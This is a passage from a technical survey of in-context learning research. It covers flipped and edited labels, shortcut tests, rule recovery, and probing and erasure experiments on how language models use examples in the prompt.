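Researchers still disagree about whether small models change their predictions, and Kossen and colleagues reject the claim that they don't. It is also unclear whether enough examples would close the gap in certainty. Agarwal and colleagues' study of many-shot prompting concluded that hundreds of examples can override biases from training where a few cannot. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts far longer prompts than the Llama and Falcon models did. The two findings are therefore compatible, because the older models may have run out of room for examples or may have had a limit that Gemini lacks.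 Krishna Kumar cites the many-shot study as evidence that smaller models struggle even with hundreds of examples, but a study of one large model can't show that.

### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Training a model to follow instructions can make it less likely to follow flipped examples. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned versions. When every label in the examples was flipped, PaLM's accuracy against the correct labels fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. Yet the tuned models were better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", with the smallest improving by 9.6 points. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened both the models' reliance on the usual meanings of labels and their ability to learn from examples, but the reliance more.

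This may not hold for every kind of instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002, the model that readily reversed its answers, belongs to OpenAI's InstructGPT family, which was also instruction-tuned.

Symbol tuning is further training meant to make models rely on their examples. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) took 22 language datasets, removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as "Foo", from a pool of about 30,000. With no instructions or meaningful labels, a model has to work out the rule from the examples.

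This training included no flipped labels, but Flan-PaLM's ability to follow them improved by 26.5 points in the model with 8 billion weights, 33.7 in the one with 62 billion and 34.0 in the one with 540 billion. Wei, Hou and colleagues describe the lost ability as restored, which is fair in that the models now did about as well as the original PaLM or better. On average, though, they still did not score significantly above chance.

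The smallest model's accuracy on ordinary tasks with instructions and normal labels fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, apparently because weakening its tendencies also weakened the useful ones. The two larger models gained 1.2 and 2.2 points on the same tasks.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Examples can do harm even when all their answers are right. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, a study from May 2026, edited the texts in the examples and updated the labels wherever the meaning changed. A favourable film review could become "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", with the label "negative". The task, stated in each prompt, was still to judge sentiment.

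The study used 32 examples and tested 15 models on both ordinary reviews and edited ones. These are three of them:

| Model | Test reviews | No examples | Ordinary examples | Half edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Edited | 93.6% | 48.0% | 56.8% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Ordinary | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
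| Qwen2.5 32B | Edited | 79.1% | 37.3% | 90.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemma 4 2B | Ordinary | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 2B | Edited | 52.7% | 46.1% | 39.1% | 28.8% |

Llama 2 7B behaved much like the invented model that learned to give the opposite answer to every question. Edited examples raised its score on edited reviews from 48.0% to 88.7%, but its score on ordinary reviews fell by about as much. Its average score across the two kinds of review was highest with no examples.

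By contrast, the edited examples brought Qwen2.5 32B to 99.2% on the edited reviews without making it worse on the ordinary ones. A mix of edited and ordinary examples worked nearly as well. Gemma 4 2B got worse on both kinds of review. The same correct examples can therefore largely fix one model, shift the errors of another and make a third worse.

Ordinary examples did harm too, lowering accuracy on the edited reviews in 11 of the 15 models, sometimes to below chance. An edited review shares most of its words with an ordinary one that has the opposite label, so a model that classifies by finding similar examples would tend to give it the wrong label. When only a few of the examples were edited, edits that changed the wording more did less harm, which fits this explanation.

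Replacing the reviews with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", reduced Llama 2 7B's performance less, and the model still scored 85.6% on ordinary reviews. A lack of relevant examples therefore does not fully explain the larger reduction.

### Contextual evidence shift

The study's explanation is that examples convey the rule but also suggest what the inputs will look like, which features matter and what to ignore. Editing the examples changes these other cues even if the rule stays the same, which the paper calls contextual evidence shift.

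It measures the shift by the weight w that the model gives to each example, with all the weights adding up to 1:

```
m = sum of w over the edited examples
```

If all examples count equally, m is the share of examples that are edited. If 8 of 32 examples are edited (25%), but each counts three times as much as an ordinary one because it is closer to the question, then m is 24/(24 + 24), or 50%. An example is useful if removing it would raise the error rate and harmful if removing it would lower the rate. A correct edited example can therefore be harmful for ordinary questions and useful for edited ones.

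Placement mattered, though not always as this illustration would suggest. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama 2 7B scored 72.9% when the edited examples were placed at random and 58.1% when they came last. For Llama 3.1 8B, putting them last raised the score from 88.6% to 92.8%. The researchers also didn't measure the weights directly, so a suitable value of m could be found for almost any result. The paper presents the idea as an abstraction, and it is more useful for describing the problem than for predicting which models will be affected.

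The effect extended to arithmetic. The researchers added irrelevant numbers to 16 worked problems, leaving the solutions unchanged. On the harder of two sets of problems, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B versions held steady. Shi and colleagues had found almost no such drop, but they used a single example, about peaches, and a different model. Anyone who adds distracting details to every example to teach a model to ignore them should also test the model on problems without such details.

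### How far a flipped label resembles a real fault

A systematic error is also a habit from training that examples have to overcome, so the flipped-label results seem to apply directly. They suggest that a handful of examples may only partly override the habit. Even after a large drop in the error rate, from 80% to 50%, the old tendency may still determine half the answers. The results also suggest checking the model's probabilities, since a new answer that is only slightly more probable than the old one could easily change back.

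Flipped labels are probably a harder test than correcting a failure, because the model has to abandon a right answer rather than a wrong one. Many texts in the training data connect praise with the word "positive", and hardly any connect it with "negative". When a model ignores the word "not", however, the training data, the instruction and the meaning of the labels all support the same answer as the corrective examples. A model that resists flipped labels might therefore still respond to those examples. Its resistance may even be sensible, since reversed labels in a real prompt are more likely to be a mistake than a request.

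In another respect, the flipped test is easier than correcting a real fault, because every example plainly shows the reversal and the new rule is the old one with two words swapped. A real fault may affect only some inputs, and many correct examples, like the ten bets in Hindsight Neglect, fit the wrong rule as well as the right one. A model that succeeds with flipped labels may therefore still fail to learn which inputs an exception covers.

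Whether a correction works may depend on its position in the prompt. When Kossen and colleagues switched from flipped labels to ordinary ones halfway through the examples, or the other way round, the models leaned towards whichever kind came last, although they had seen equal numbers of both. Five examples at the top of a long conversation could similarly lose their effect if later text reintroduces the old behaviour.

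The edited reviews model a real fault more closely than flipped labels do. With the edited reviews, the answer counted as correct is also the true one, the misleading cue is in the wording, and results on the ordinary reviews immediately show whether a correction has gone too far.

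## Tests on inputs unlike the examples

A shortcut shows up only in tests where it gives wrong answers. Researchers have built such tests for compass directions, film reviews, grammar and artificial puzzles. Many models did much worse on them than an ordinary test would suggest, although the cause was not always a shortcut.

### Lakes and islands

Someone walking south along the east shore of a lake has the water to the west, but on the east shore of an island the water is to the east. Questions about the two situations use nearly the same words but need opposite rules.

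*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion weights, on 5,760 questions about cardinal directions from six templates. In the four templates about lakes, parks and roads, the answer is the opposite of the side named in the question, and in the two about islands it is the side named.

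In one experiment, the prompt contained 16 solved questions from the simplest lake template, and the test used the other five templates. Accuracy fell from 7.35% without examples to 3.75% with them. Random guessing among the eight directions would score 12.5%. Andreakis and colleagues conclude that the model learned a shortcut, "answer with the opposite of the named shore", and applied it where it was wrong. Only the island templates invert the rule, although they describe all five test templates as doing so.

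A copy of the model fine-tuned on lake questions did follow this shortcut. It was nearly perfect on the three templates that share the lake rule, scored 0% on islands, and got 58.73% overall. The prompted model can't have followed the same shortcut consistently, because it would then have scored about 60% instead of 3.75%.

The model may simply have been copying from the question. Without examples, 72% of its errors across the whole benchmark repeated a direction from the question, and it favoured the first one, the direction of travel. That answer is always wrong, because the lake or sea is always to one side of the walker.

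Another experiment also counts against the shortcut explanation. Its examples came from all six templates, and the test questions differed from them only in beginning with "She is". Accuracy fell from 7.40% to 2.60%, about as much as in the lake experiment, although the spatial rule was the same. Andreakis and colleagues used one random set of 16 examples per experiment, so the choice of examples may explain both drops.

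In some of the other experiments, accuracy rose because the examples taught the model to answer with a single lower-case word. With examples from all the templates, accuracy rose from 4.38% to 11.43% with 16 examples and 20.00% with 400. But 400 lake examples gave only 12.79% on the other templates, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. The model answered "south" to 3,380 of the 4,800 questions.

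All the tests with examples used this very small model. In 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 92% on the benchmark without examples, so the results are weak evidence of how larger models would respond to examples.

### Planted trigger words

Researchers who plant a shortcut in the examples know what to test for. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a trigger to the end of every example with one particular label, such as every positive review. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test reviews with the opposite label. A model that relies on the trigger instead of judging the review will give the wrong label.

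With four examples in the prompt, OPT-13B classified 96.0% of ordinary film reviews correctly. Its accuracy was 20.6 points lower on reviews with a misleading trigger word and 33.7 points lower on reviews with a misleading trigger sentence. The large version of GPT-2 fell from 63.3% to 12.2% with the trigger word alone, far below chance.

Two control tests make it fairly clear that the harm came from having the trigger in both the examples and the test reviews. Adding it only to the examples changed accuracy on ordinary reviews by less than five points in nearly every case, and adding it only to the test reviews changed accuracy by less than four. A test on ordinary reviews alone would therefore have missed the shortcut.

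Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. The results for the trigger word mostly support this. On the film reviews above, the word lowered the smallest OPT model's score by 5.8 points and the largest's by 20.6. The results for the trigger sentence were less consistent. On product reviews, it lowered the largest model's score by 34.6 points and the three smaller models' scores by between 49 and 59.

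Putting a trigger in one of the eight examples did more damage than putting it in four. This is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian formula, since four examples should be stronger evidence for the shortcut than one. Triggers at the end of the text were the most harmful, and writing the examples in a biblical or Shakespearean style also worked as a trigger. The style result is the most relevant to ordinary prompts, because someone who writes all the corrective examples in one sitting may well give them a common style or a recurring phrase without noticing. However, the models in this study are old, and none had more than 13 billion weights.

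### Grammar or word order

To turn "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" into a question, one moves "have" to the front. A model could learn this as "move the main auxiliary verb" or as "move the first auxiliary verb", and both rules give the right answer here. They give different answers for this sentence:

- Statement: My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks.
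- Moving the main auxiliary: Haven't my zebras that have admired the newt observed the peacocks?
- Moving the first auxiliary: Have my zebras that admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks?

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten models up to eight examples that fitted both rules, then tested them on 100 sentences that fitted only the first. They also tested the models on 100 sentences like the examples, to check that they could do the task at all. In a second task, the models had to change verbs from the past to the present tense. They could make the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun, as in the tests of nested grammar.

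All the models except GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on sentences like the examples. Results varied widely on sentences unlike the examples, and model size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters, was better at forming questions than Llama 2, with 70 billion. GPT-4 and code-davinci-002 did best overall. When the examples included reasoning written as Python code, both scored about 97% on the questions. When variable names such as "main_subject" were replaced with invented words, code-davinci-002's score fell to 76%, while GPT-4's fell only to 96%.

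Mueller and colleagues suggest that training on computer code helps because code, like grammar, has parts nested inside other parts. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained its models. The evidence that reinforcement learning from human ratings does harm is even weaker. It comes mainly from one model, text-davinci-003, and the researchers call it preliminary.

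When the models formed questions incorrectly, they usually moved the auxiliary without a negation, rather than the first auxiliary, which was the shortcut the test was built to detect. Given a sentence with "has" and "hasn't", they began the question with "Has", whether or not it was the main verb. Half of the verbs in the examples were negative, so this preference probably came from training. If the test sentences had always put "hasn't" in the inner clause, the test would have missed this error and the models would have scored nearly perfectly.

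The same study tested whether models can identify when one sentence follows from another. The eight examples came from MNLI, and the test came from HANS, a dataset in which the two sentences always share most of their words. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" doesn't mean that the lawyer advised the actor. A model that outputs "yes" whenever the words overlap would score 100% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and 0% on pairs where it doesn't. In some prompts, the examples also included reasoning describing each sentence's grammar.

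| Model | Follows | Follows, with reasoning | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56% | 99% | 82% | 2% |
| text-davinci-002 | 72% | 97% | 91% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 97% | 64% | 58% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 100% | 39% | 46% |
| CodeLlama | 89% | 68% | 69% | 79% |

Most models leaned towards "yes", and the worked reasoning made this worse in many of them. With the reasoning, GPT-3 answered "yes" to almost everything, which looks like an improvement from near chance to near perfection if one reads only the first two columns.

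The reasoning in the prompt may partly explain the poor result. In the sample prompt, it lists the subject and verb of each sentence and then gives the answer, without explaining how the answer follows from them. Better reasoning might have helped, so the result is evidence against this prompt more than against chain of thought in general.

### Nine formal tasks

The largest of these experiments is in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025; revised February 2026). It covers nine tasks and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. The prompts contained 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions.

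The paper takes its definition of learning from a branch of theory called probably approximately correct learning. Suppose a model f sees examples drawn from a distribution P. It has learned the task if its error is also low on a test set E drawn from any other distribution Q:

```
P( error(f, E) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ     for every Q
```

Here error(f, E) is the share of E that the model gets wrong, ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding ε. Both ε and δ must be below one half.

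This standard is demanding because Q can be any distribution, including one made up almost entirely of inputs the model gets wrong. In the usual version of the theory, the test inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. Few learners of any kind would meet this standard, so a model that fails may still have learned something. Still, the definition comes close to describing repair, which also requires the model to be right on inputs unlike the examples.

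A random generator produced the inputs one symbol at a time. De Wynter changed its probabilities to create five test sets for each task, the first like the examples and the others increasingly unlike them. The inputs were mostly strings of symbols, so they were unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. To limit the effect of memorisation, De Wynter also gave 5% of the items a wrong label, so a model that had learned the task itself would score about 95%.

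The second column gives the best average accuracy that any prompt style achieved, and the third gives the best with random words in place of the instruction. The last column gives the average input length in characters, first for the test set most like the examples and then for the one least like them.

| Task | Best prompt | Nonsense instruction | Input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 80% | 18, 17 |
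| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 92% | 40, 179 |
| Is the second half the first half reversed? | 61% | 51% | 86, 567 |
| Do these operations on a list give this result? | 73% | 56% | 97, 263 |
| Is this vending machine's balance right? | 81% | 78% | 105, 128 |
| Do these moves join two parts of a path through a maze? | 77% | 74% | 174, 178 |
| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63% | 54% | 429, 498 |
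| Does this path visit every point of the graph once? | 89% | 68% | 695, 851 |
| What is the vending machine's balance? | 16% | 8% | not given |

Average accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 examples in seven of the nine tasks. In four of those seven, it peaked at 100, the largest number tried, so more examples might have helped. A developer who stopped at five or ten examples would usually have missed much of the gain.

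Prompts with nonsense instructions scored within three points of the best real prompt on four tasks but as much as 21 points lower on the others. They needed many examples to score that well. Where the scores were close, the models must have inferred the task, or something correlated with it, from the examples.

Accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the examples, but usually not by much. De Wynter reports the trend as a slope, which works out to a drop of about 2 points over the whole range for prompts with an ordinary instruction and about 6 points for chain of thought. GPT-4o with chain of thought had the largest drop, at about 11 points. De Wynter concludes that models pick up regularities in the prompt and do not learn the task robustly, particularly when the examples include reasoning.

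Shortcuts may not have caused the whole drop. The unfamiliar inputs were often much longer, and performance fell most on the reversal task, where length grew most. Unreadable answers also counted as wrong, and once de Wynter excluded them, the extra sensitivity of chain of thought became hard to see. Some of the drop may therefore reflect reasoning that ended without a usable answer.

GPT-4o averaged 63% with an ordinary instruction whether its examples had both labels or only one. Examples that all have the same label can't show how the two labels differ, so when GPT-4o also had an instruction, it seems on average to have learned little about this difference from its examples.

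The study also covers only artificial tasks and leaves out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but still struggle with unfamiliar inputs. Because the artificial inputs keep the models from relying on what they already know, the study is a good test of learning from examples. But it is a poor guide to failures such as ignoring "not", where the right examples may only need to bring out an ability the model already has.

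### Asking the model for its rule

Another way to find out what a model learned from its examples is to ask it to state the rule. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, October 2026) tested four models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each was given 100 or 200 examples of items labelled HELP or HURT. The items had seven or eight features, each low, medium or high, and at most four of them affected the label. A typical rule might be that an item helps if its first feature is medium or high and its fifth is low or medium.

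Liu and colleagues listed every possible rule and checked whether only one fit the examples. Only one did in all 48 cases with 200 examples and in 47 of the 48 with 100. In those cases, ambiguous examples could not explain why a model stated the wrong rule.

The models predicted the labels of new items with 67% to 83% accuracy. When they had to state a rule and then apply it to the same kind of items, accuracy fell to between 50% and 63%, and guessing would give 50%. No model named exactly the right features. On average, they listed about seven, which is nearly all of the features. On a real mushroom dataset, Qwen2.5-72B predicted 96% of the labels correctly, but its stated rule was correct for only 67%.

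Liu and colleagues conclude that good predictions don't imply that a model has recovered the rule. A model might also use a rule it cannot put into words, so a wrong statement of the rule doesn't prove that the model used a wrong one. The prediction scores of 67% to 83% are better evidence, because a model that had found the only rule consistent with its examples would have scored close to 100%. The scores look more like those of a model that compares each new item with similar examples or follows a rule that is only roughly right.

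The researchers then told the models parts of the rule. Naming the relevant features helped when an item had to meet every condition, and four models then stated between 19% and 84% of these rules correctly. It did not help when meeting any one condition was enough. Adding the correct levels raised those scores to between 81% and 100%, but the features and their levels are the whole rule in both cases, so the models only had to repeat it.

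Adding one wrong level to each feature in the hint reduced rule recovery in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and rule type. Mistral 24B, which had stated every single-condition rule correctly, now got only 16% of them right, even though the prompt included at least 100 examples that could have contradicted the hint. A small mistake in an instruction can apparently outweigh many correct examples.

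### Which examples rule out a shortcut

Examples on which a shortcut gives a wrong answer count against it, but a few examples usually leave many possible rules, and the person writing the prompt may have thought of only one or two. Liu and colleagues counted how many wrong rules still fitted after a given number of random examples. These are the median counts:

| An item helps if it meets | After 5 examples | After 12 | After 30 |
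|---|---|---|---|
| All of 3 conditions | 1,013 | 24 | 0 |
| All of 4 conditions | 2,091 | 88 | 0 |
| Any of 3 conditions | 82 | 2 | 0 |
| Any of 4 conditions | 95 | 3 | 1 |
| At least 2 of 3 conditions | 9,881 | 251 | 0 |
| At least 3 of 4 conditions | 41,537 | 660 | 4 |

The random draw of examples accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in how many were needed to identify a rule, so it mattered more than the rule itself. Which label was more useful depended on the type of rule. When an item had to meet every condition, HELP examples were the first to eliminate about nine out of ten wrong rules, because each one shows a combination that meets all the conditions, while a HURT example shows only that something was missing. When any one condition was enough, HURT examples eliminated nearly all the wrong rules.

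A tester can write pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature that matters and have different correct answers, instead of drawing inputs at random. Any rule that ignores this feature gives both inputs the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong. The pair therefore eliminates every such rule, including ones nobody thought of. A rule that relies on a planted trigger also fails if both inputs contain the trigger.

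One pair is not always enough. Here are four questions about a beagle and the answers that different rules would give:

| Rule | Is it a dog? | Is it not a dog? | Is it a cat? | Is it not a cat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the negation (intended) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ignore "not" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ignore "not", then say the opposite | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Say "no" if the question contains "not" | Yes | No | No | No |

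The two questions about dogs rule out the second and third rules. Ruling out the last rule requires the question "Is it not a cat?" The four questions together leave only the intended rule. Each answer is correct for two of them, so a preference for one word can't produce the right pattern.

The Bayesian formula shows why adding more negated questions is not a substitute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially gives 98% of the weight to ignoring "not", 1% to reading it, and 1% to saying the opposite. Suppose also that each answer is four times as probable under a rule that predicts it as under one that doesn't. The weights after the examples would be:

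| Examples in the prompt | Read the negation | Ignore "not" | Say the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 negated questions | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 4 matched pairs | 72% | 28% | 0.3% |
| 12 negated questions | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 6 matched pairs | 98% | 2% | 0% |

Matched pairs remove the original fault more slowly than negated questions do, because only half of the questions are evidence against it. But they also prevent the model from saying the opposite.

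When a model wrongly uses irrelevant information, the test needs a different kind of pair, in which that information changes and the answer does not. For the kiwi problem, the pair would describe the same harvest with and without the mention of the five small kiwis, and the answer to both would be 190.

### Whether contrasting examples work in practice

The argument for this is stronger than the experimental evidence. Examples that fitted only one rule helped in the sports task of Tong and colleagues. Mixing edited film reviews with ordinary ones largely fixed the failure in Qwen2.5 32B but helped Llama 2 7B much less.

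Two experiments with small models found almost no benefit. Examples with irrelevant statements did not help Llama 3 8B or Phi-3 ignore such statements. Andreakis and colleagues also tried prompts with examples from lake, park and island questions, so that the word "shore" could appear with both rules. Gemma 3 1B's accuracy on the remaining templates rose from 8.33% to 8.51% with 16 examples and 11.08% with 400, still below chance. But the model could barely do the task in any form, and examples can't help a model choose a rule it is unable to apply.

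Liu and colleagues gave much larger models examples that ruled out every wrong rule, and the models still got between a sixth and a third of the new items wrong. So examples that determine the rule are not enough for a model to get new items right, though they may well be necessary.

None of these experiments compared matched pairs with the same number of unmatched examples. An experiment on negation could use two prompts, one with four matched pairs and the other with eight unrelated questions. Both prompts would have the same number of negated questions and the same number of "yes" answers. The test should also include affirmative questions and questions with other negative words, such as "never".

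## Measurements inside the model

A model that keeps getting a question wrong may lack the information it needs, or it may have the information and fail to use it. Examples in the prompt can elicit the information only in the second case. The model's answers can look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers measure its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token in a prompt.

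### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from these activations. For example, they might record a model's activations on a thousand sentences, half of them negated, and train a probe to tell the two halves apart. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about negation. Most probes multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, because a more powerful classifier might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. If a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

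Activations carry a great deal of information that has no effect on a given answer, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "deployable" if it helps cause the model's response and "inert" if it doesn't.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the activations while the model is running, for example by erasing that information, and check whether the answer changes. Yoon and colleagues did something similar when they blocked attention heads on negated questions. Almost any change to the activations can make the model's answers somewhat worse, so the test also needs a control that erases something unrelated.

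### A hidden grid of words

Lepori and colleagues found a failure in which the information seemed to be present but unused. Here is a small version of their task, with 12 words on a grid:

```
apple   lime    fig     pear
plum    mango   date    olive
grape   lemon   peach   cherry
```

The model never sees the grid. It sees a random walk, which is a list of words in which each one is next to the previous one on the grid, and then some pairs that follow a rule:

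```
apple, lime, mango, date, fig, pear, olive, cherry, peach, lemon, ...
apple -> fig
lime -> pear
plum -> date
grape -> peach
mango ->
```

The rule is to move two steps to the right, so the answer is "olive". "Mango" and "olive" are never neighbours in the walk, so the model has to work out where the words are and can't just look for a word that came right after "mango".

Lepori and colleagues tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B on grids of 16 and 25 words. As the walk got longer, the distances between the words' activations generally came to match their distances on the grid. Yet accuracy on the two-step rule was only about 40% on the 16-word grid, one of the better results.

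To check whether the models had failed to learn the rule from the pairs, the researchers listed every word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy was much higher, above 75% for some models on the smaller grid, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The activations also matched the grid less well for words in the pairs than for the same words in the walk. The researchers conclude that the models' representation of the grid was largely inert.

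GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning models from 2025, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to perfect when the prompt listed the coordinates.

Lepori and colleagues also tried putting three solved cases before the question, all with the same words in the same positions. Accuracy remained poor.

### Solved examples from other grids

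Matsutani and colleagues had more success with a different kind of example in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Each of their examples had its own walk, pairs and answer, and placed the names of fruits in different positions. A model could therefore not copy an answer from an example, but it could see how the walk, the pairs and the answer were related. (Even the prompts they count as having no examples contained a few pairs to show the rule.)

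The tests covered nine models, including the three commercial ones mentioned earlier, and used up to 32 examples. With more examples, accuracy rose and then levelled off in three Qwen3 base models on all five layouts, which included a triangular grid and one whose edges wrapped around. Accuracy also rose when the examples came from different layouts than the question. Among the commercial models, GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 examples.

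Accuracy was much lower when the examples left out the walks, and lower still when they included the walks but gave random answers. Random answers had done little harm in many of the classification tasks that Min and colleagues tested. In the grid task, though, random answers would make the pairs look unrelated to the walk, so the drop in accuracy is compatible with elicitation.

### The same map in different directions

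To see what the examples changed, Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe to predict which words were neighbours on the grid:

```
P(u and v are neighbours) = σ(β − ‖Wᵀh_u − Wᵀh_v‖²)
```

Here h_u is the average of the activations for word u in the walk. For most layouts, the matrix W reduces the thousands of numbers in h_u to two coordinates, which give the word's position on a map. The function σ turns the result into a probability, which is higher for words that are closer together on the map, and β sets how close they must be for the probability to be high.

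The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random pair of neighbours above a random pair of words that aren't neighbours, so guessing gives 0.5. In a middle layer of Qwen3 4B, the score on the 16-word grid was 0.78 without examples and 0.76 with 16 examples. The examples did not improve the map, which was fairly rough in both cases.

The examples changed where in the activations the probe found the map. This model's activations are points in a 2,560-dimensional space, and the map lies in a plane within that space. The researchers measured the overlap between planes from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). In the last layer, the overlap was 0.19 between the planes for zero and 16 examples, but 0.88 between the planes for 16 and 32 examples. On prompts with 16 examples, a probe trained on prompts without examples scored only 0.66, while one trained on prompts with 16 examples scored 0.74.

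The average activation also moved in a direction nearly perpendicular to the plane. This alone is weak evidence that the map itself moved, because random directions in so many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The low overlap and the poor transfer between probes are better evidence.

### Erasing the map

To test whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues removed the part of each word's activations that lay in the probe's plane. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process 20 times. As a control, they removed equally large parts in random directions. The table shows how much each erasure reduced the log probability of the right answer in Qwen3 4B on the 16-word grid. A reduction of 0.1 makes the answer about 10% less probable.

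| Examples | Map erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 0.221 |
| 16 | 0.106 | 0.052 |

Erasing the map did about half as much damage as erasing random directions when the prompt had no examples, and twice as much when it had 16. The researchers repeated the comparison with three Qwen3 models on five layouts. Adding examples always increased the damage from erasing the map relative to erasing random directions, and the increase was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 cases.

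The result is much less clear in absolute terms. The damage from erasing the map rose in eight of the 15 cases and fell in seven, while the damage from random erasure fell in all 15. The examples may have made the models less sensitive to random damage while their reliance on the map stayed about the same. The control is meant to correct for such general changes, but the conclusion depends on how well it does. The erasure was also incomplete, since a new probe in the middle layer still scored about 0.7 afterwards.

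Another measurement supports the claim more directly. The activations for the words in the pairs, where Lepori and colleagues had found the map to be weak, matched the grid better with examples in the prompt than without. The models also paid more attention to the walk, relative to the pairs, when they produced the answer.

### Guessing by elimination

A model can also do fairly well on this task without using the grid. In the small version above, the four pairs use eight of the 12 words and the question uses a ninth. No word appears twice in the pairs, so the answer must be "olive", "lemon" or "cherry", and a guess among the three is right a third of the time. In the 16-word version, the six pairs and the question also leave three words, so the 40% that Lepori and colleagues found is only a little better than guessing by elimination.

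Solved examples could teach a model this shortcut, because every example shows that the answer is a word the pairs haven't used. Matsutani and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the walk in the question, which destroys the information about the grid but leaves the pairs unchanged. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well with the shuffled walk as with the real one. The three commercial models did clearly worse with the shuffled walk.

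Matsutani and colleagues also examined just the answers that were among the three remaining words. With examples in the prompt, more than a third of these were right, which is better than guessing among the three. The margin was small for Llama 3.2 3B and large for the commercial models. The researchers therefore conclude that elimination accounts for a large part of the gains, but not all of them.

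The researchers could study activations only in open models, including the Qwen3 models, which improved largely by elimination. The clearest evidence that a model used the grid comes from commercial models, whose activations the researchers could not see. This weakens the link between the measurements and the improved answers.

The case for elicitation is still fairly good. The map was present before the examples were added and did not improve with them, so the examples can't have supplied it. It is less clear that moving the map to different directions caused the better answers, since the examples could have changed something else that caused both. A stronger test would be to move the map in the same way in a prompt without examples and check whether accuracy rises.

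### Puzzles, web pages and Othello

Matsutani and colleagues also tried solved examples on more practical tasks, with open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. As in the grid task, each example came from a different situation than the question:

- ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The examples were whole puzzles with other rules.
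- Mind2Web asks for the next action on a web page, such as which button to click. The examples came from other websites.
- In the Othello task, the model sees a list of moves and must add a legal one, without being told what the game is. The examples came from other positions.

Performance improved with examples on all of these tasks. On ARC, the models rarely got a whole output grid right, so the researchers counted correct cells instead. Copying the input grid gets 51% of the cells right on ARC-AGI-1 and 57% on ARC-AGI-2, so a model can score well without finding the rule. The Othello examples may have helped simply by showing what kind of answer the task required. These tests measured only the answers, so they don't show whether the models made more use of a representation they already had.

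### Heads that carry a task

Interventions have also identified attention heads that carry information about the task from the examples to the answer. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If "Dr Velk" appears in a text and "Dr" appears again later, the head makes "Velk" more likely to come next.

Function-vector heads carry something more abstract. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), the main hypothesis is that a small set of heads transports a representation of the task through the network. Adding up the outputs of these heads at the last token of a prompt gives a function vector v, which researchers can then add to the activations h of a prompt without examples:

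```
v = sum of the heads' outputs at the last token
h ← h + α v
```

α controls the strength of the vector v. If v comes from prompts that pair words with their opposites, the model tends to answer a new prompt with opposites even though that prompt contains no such pairs. A single vector can hardly contain many pairs of opposites, so they must already have been stored in the model. This is some of the clearest evidence that examples can work by eliciting what a model has already learned, at least for simple tasks.

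Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. They disabled the most important heads of each kind and measured accuracy on prompts with ten examples. Because some heads do both jobs, they also ran a version that left those heads on. Disabling function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy, while disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights reduced it about as little as disabling random heads.

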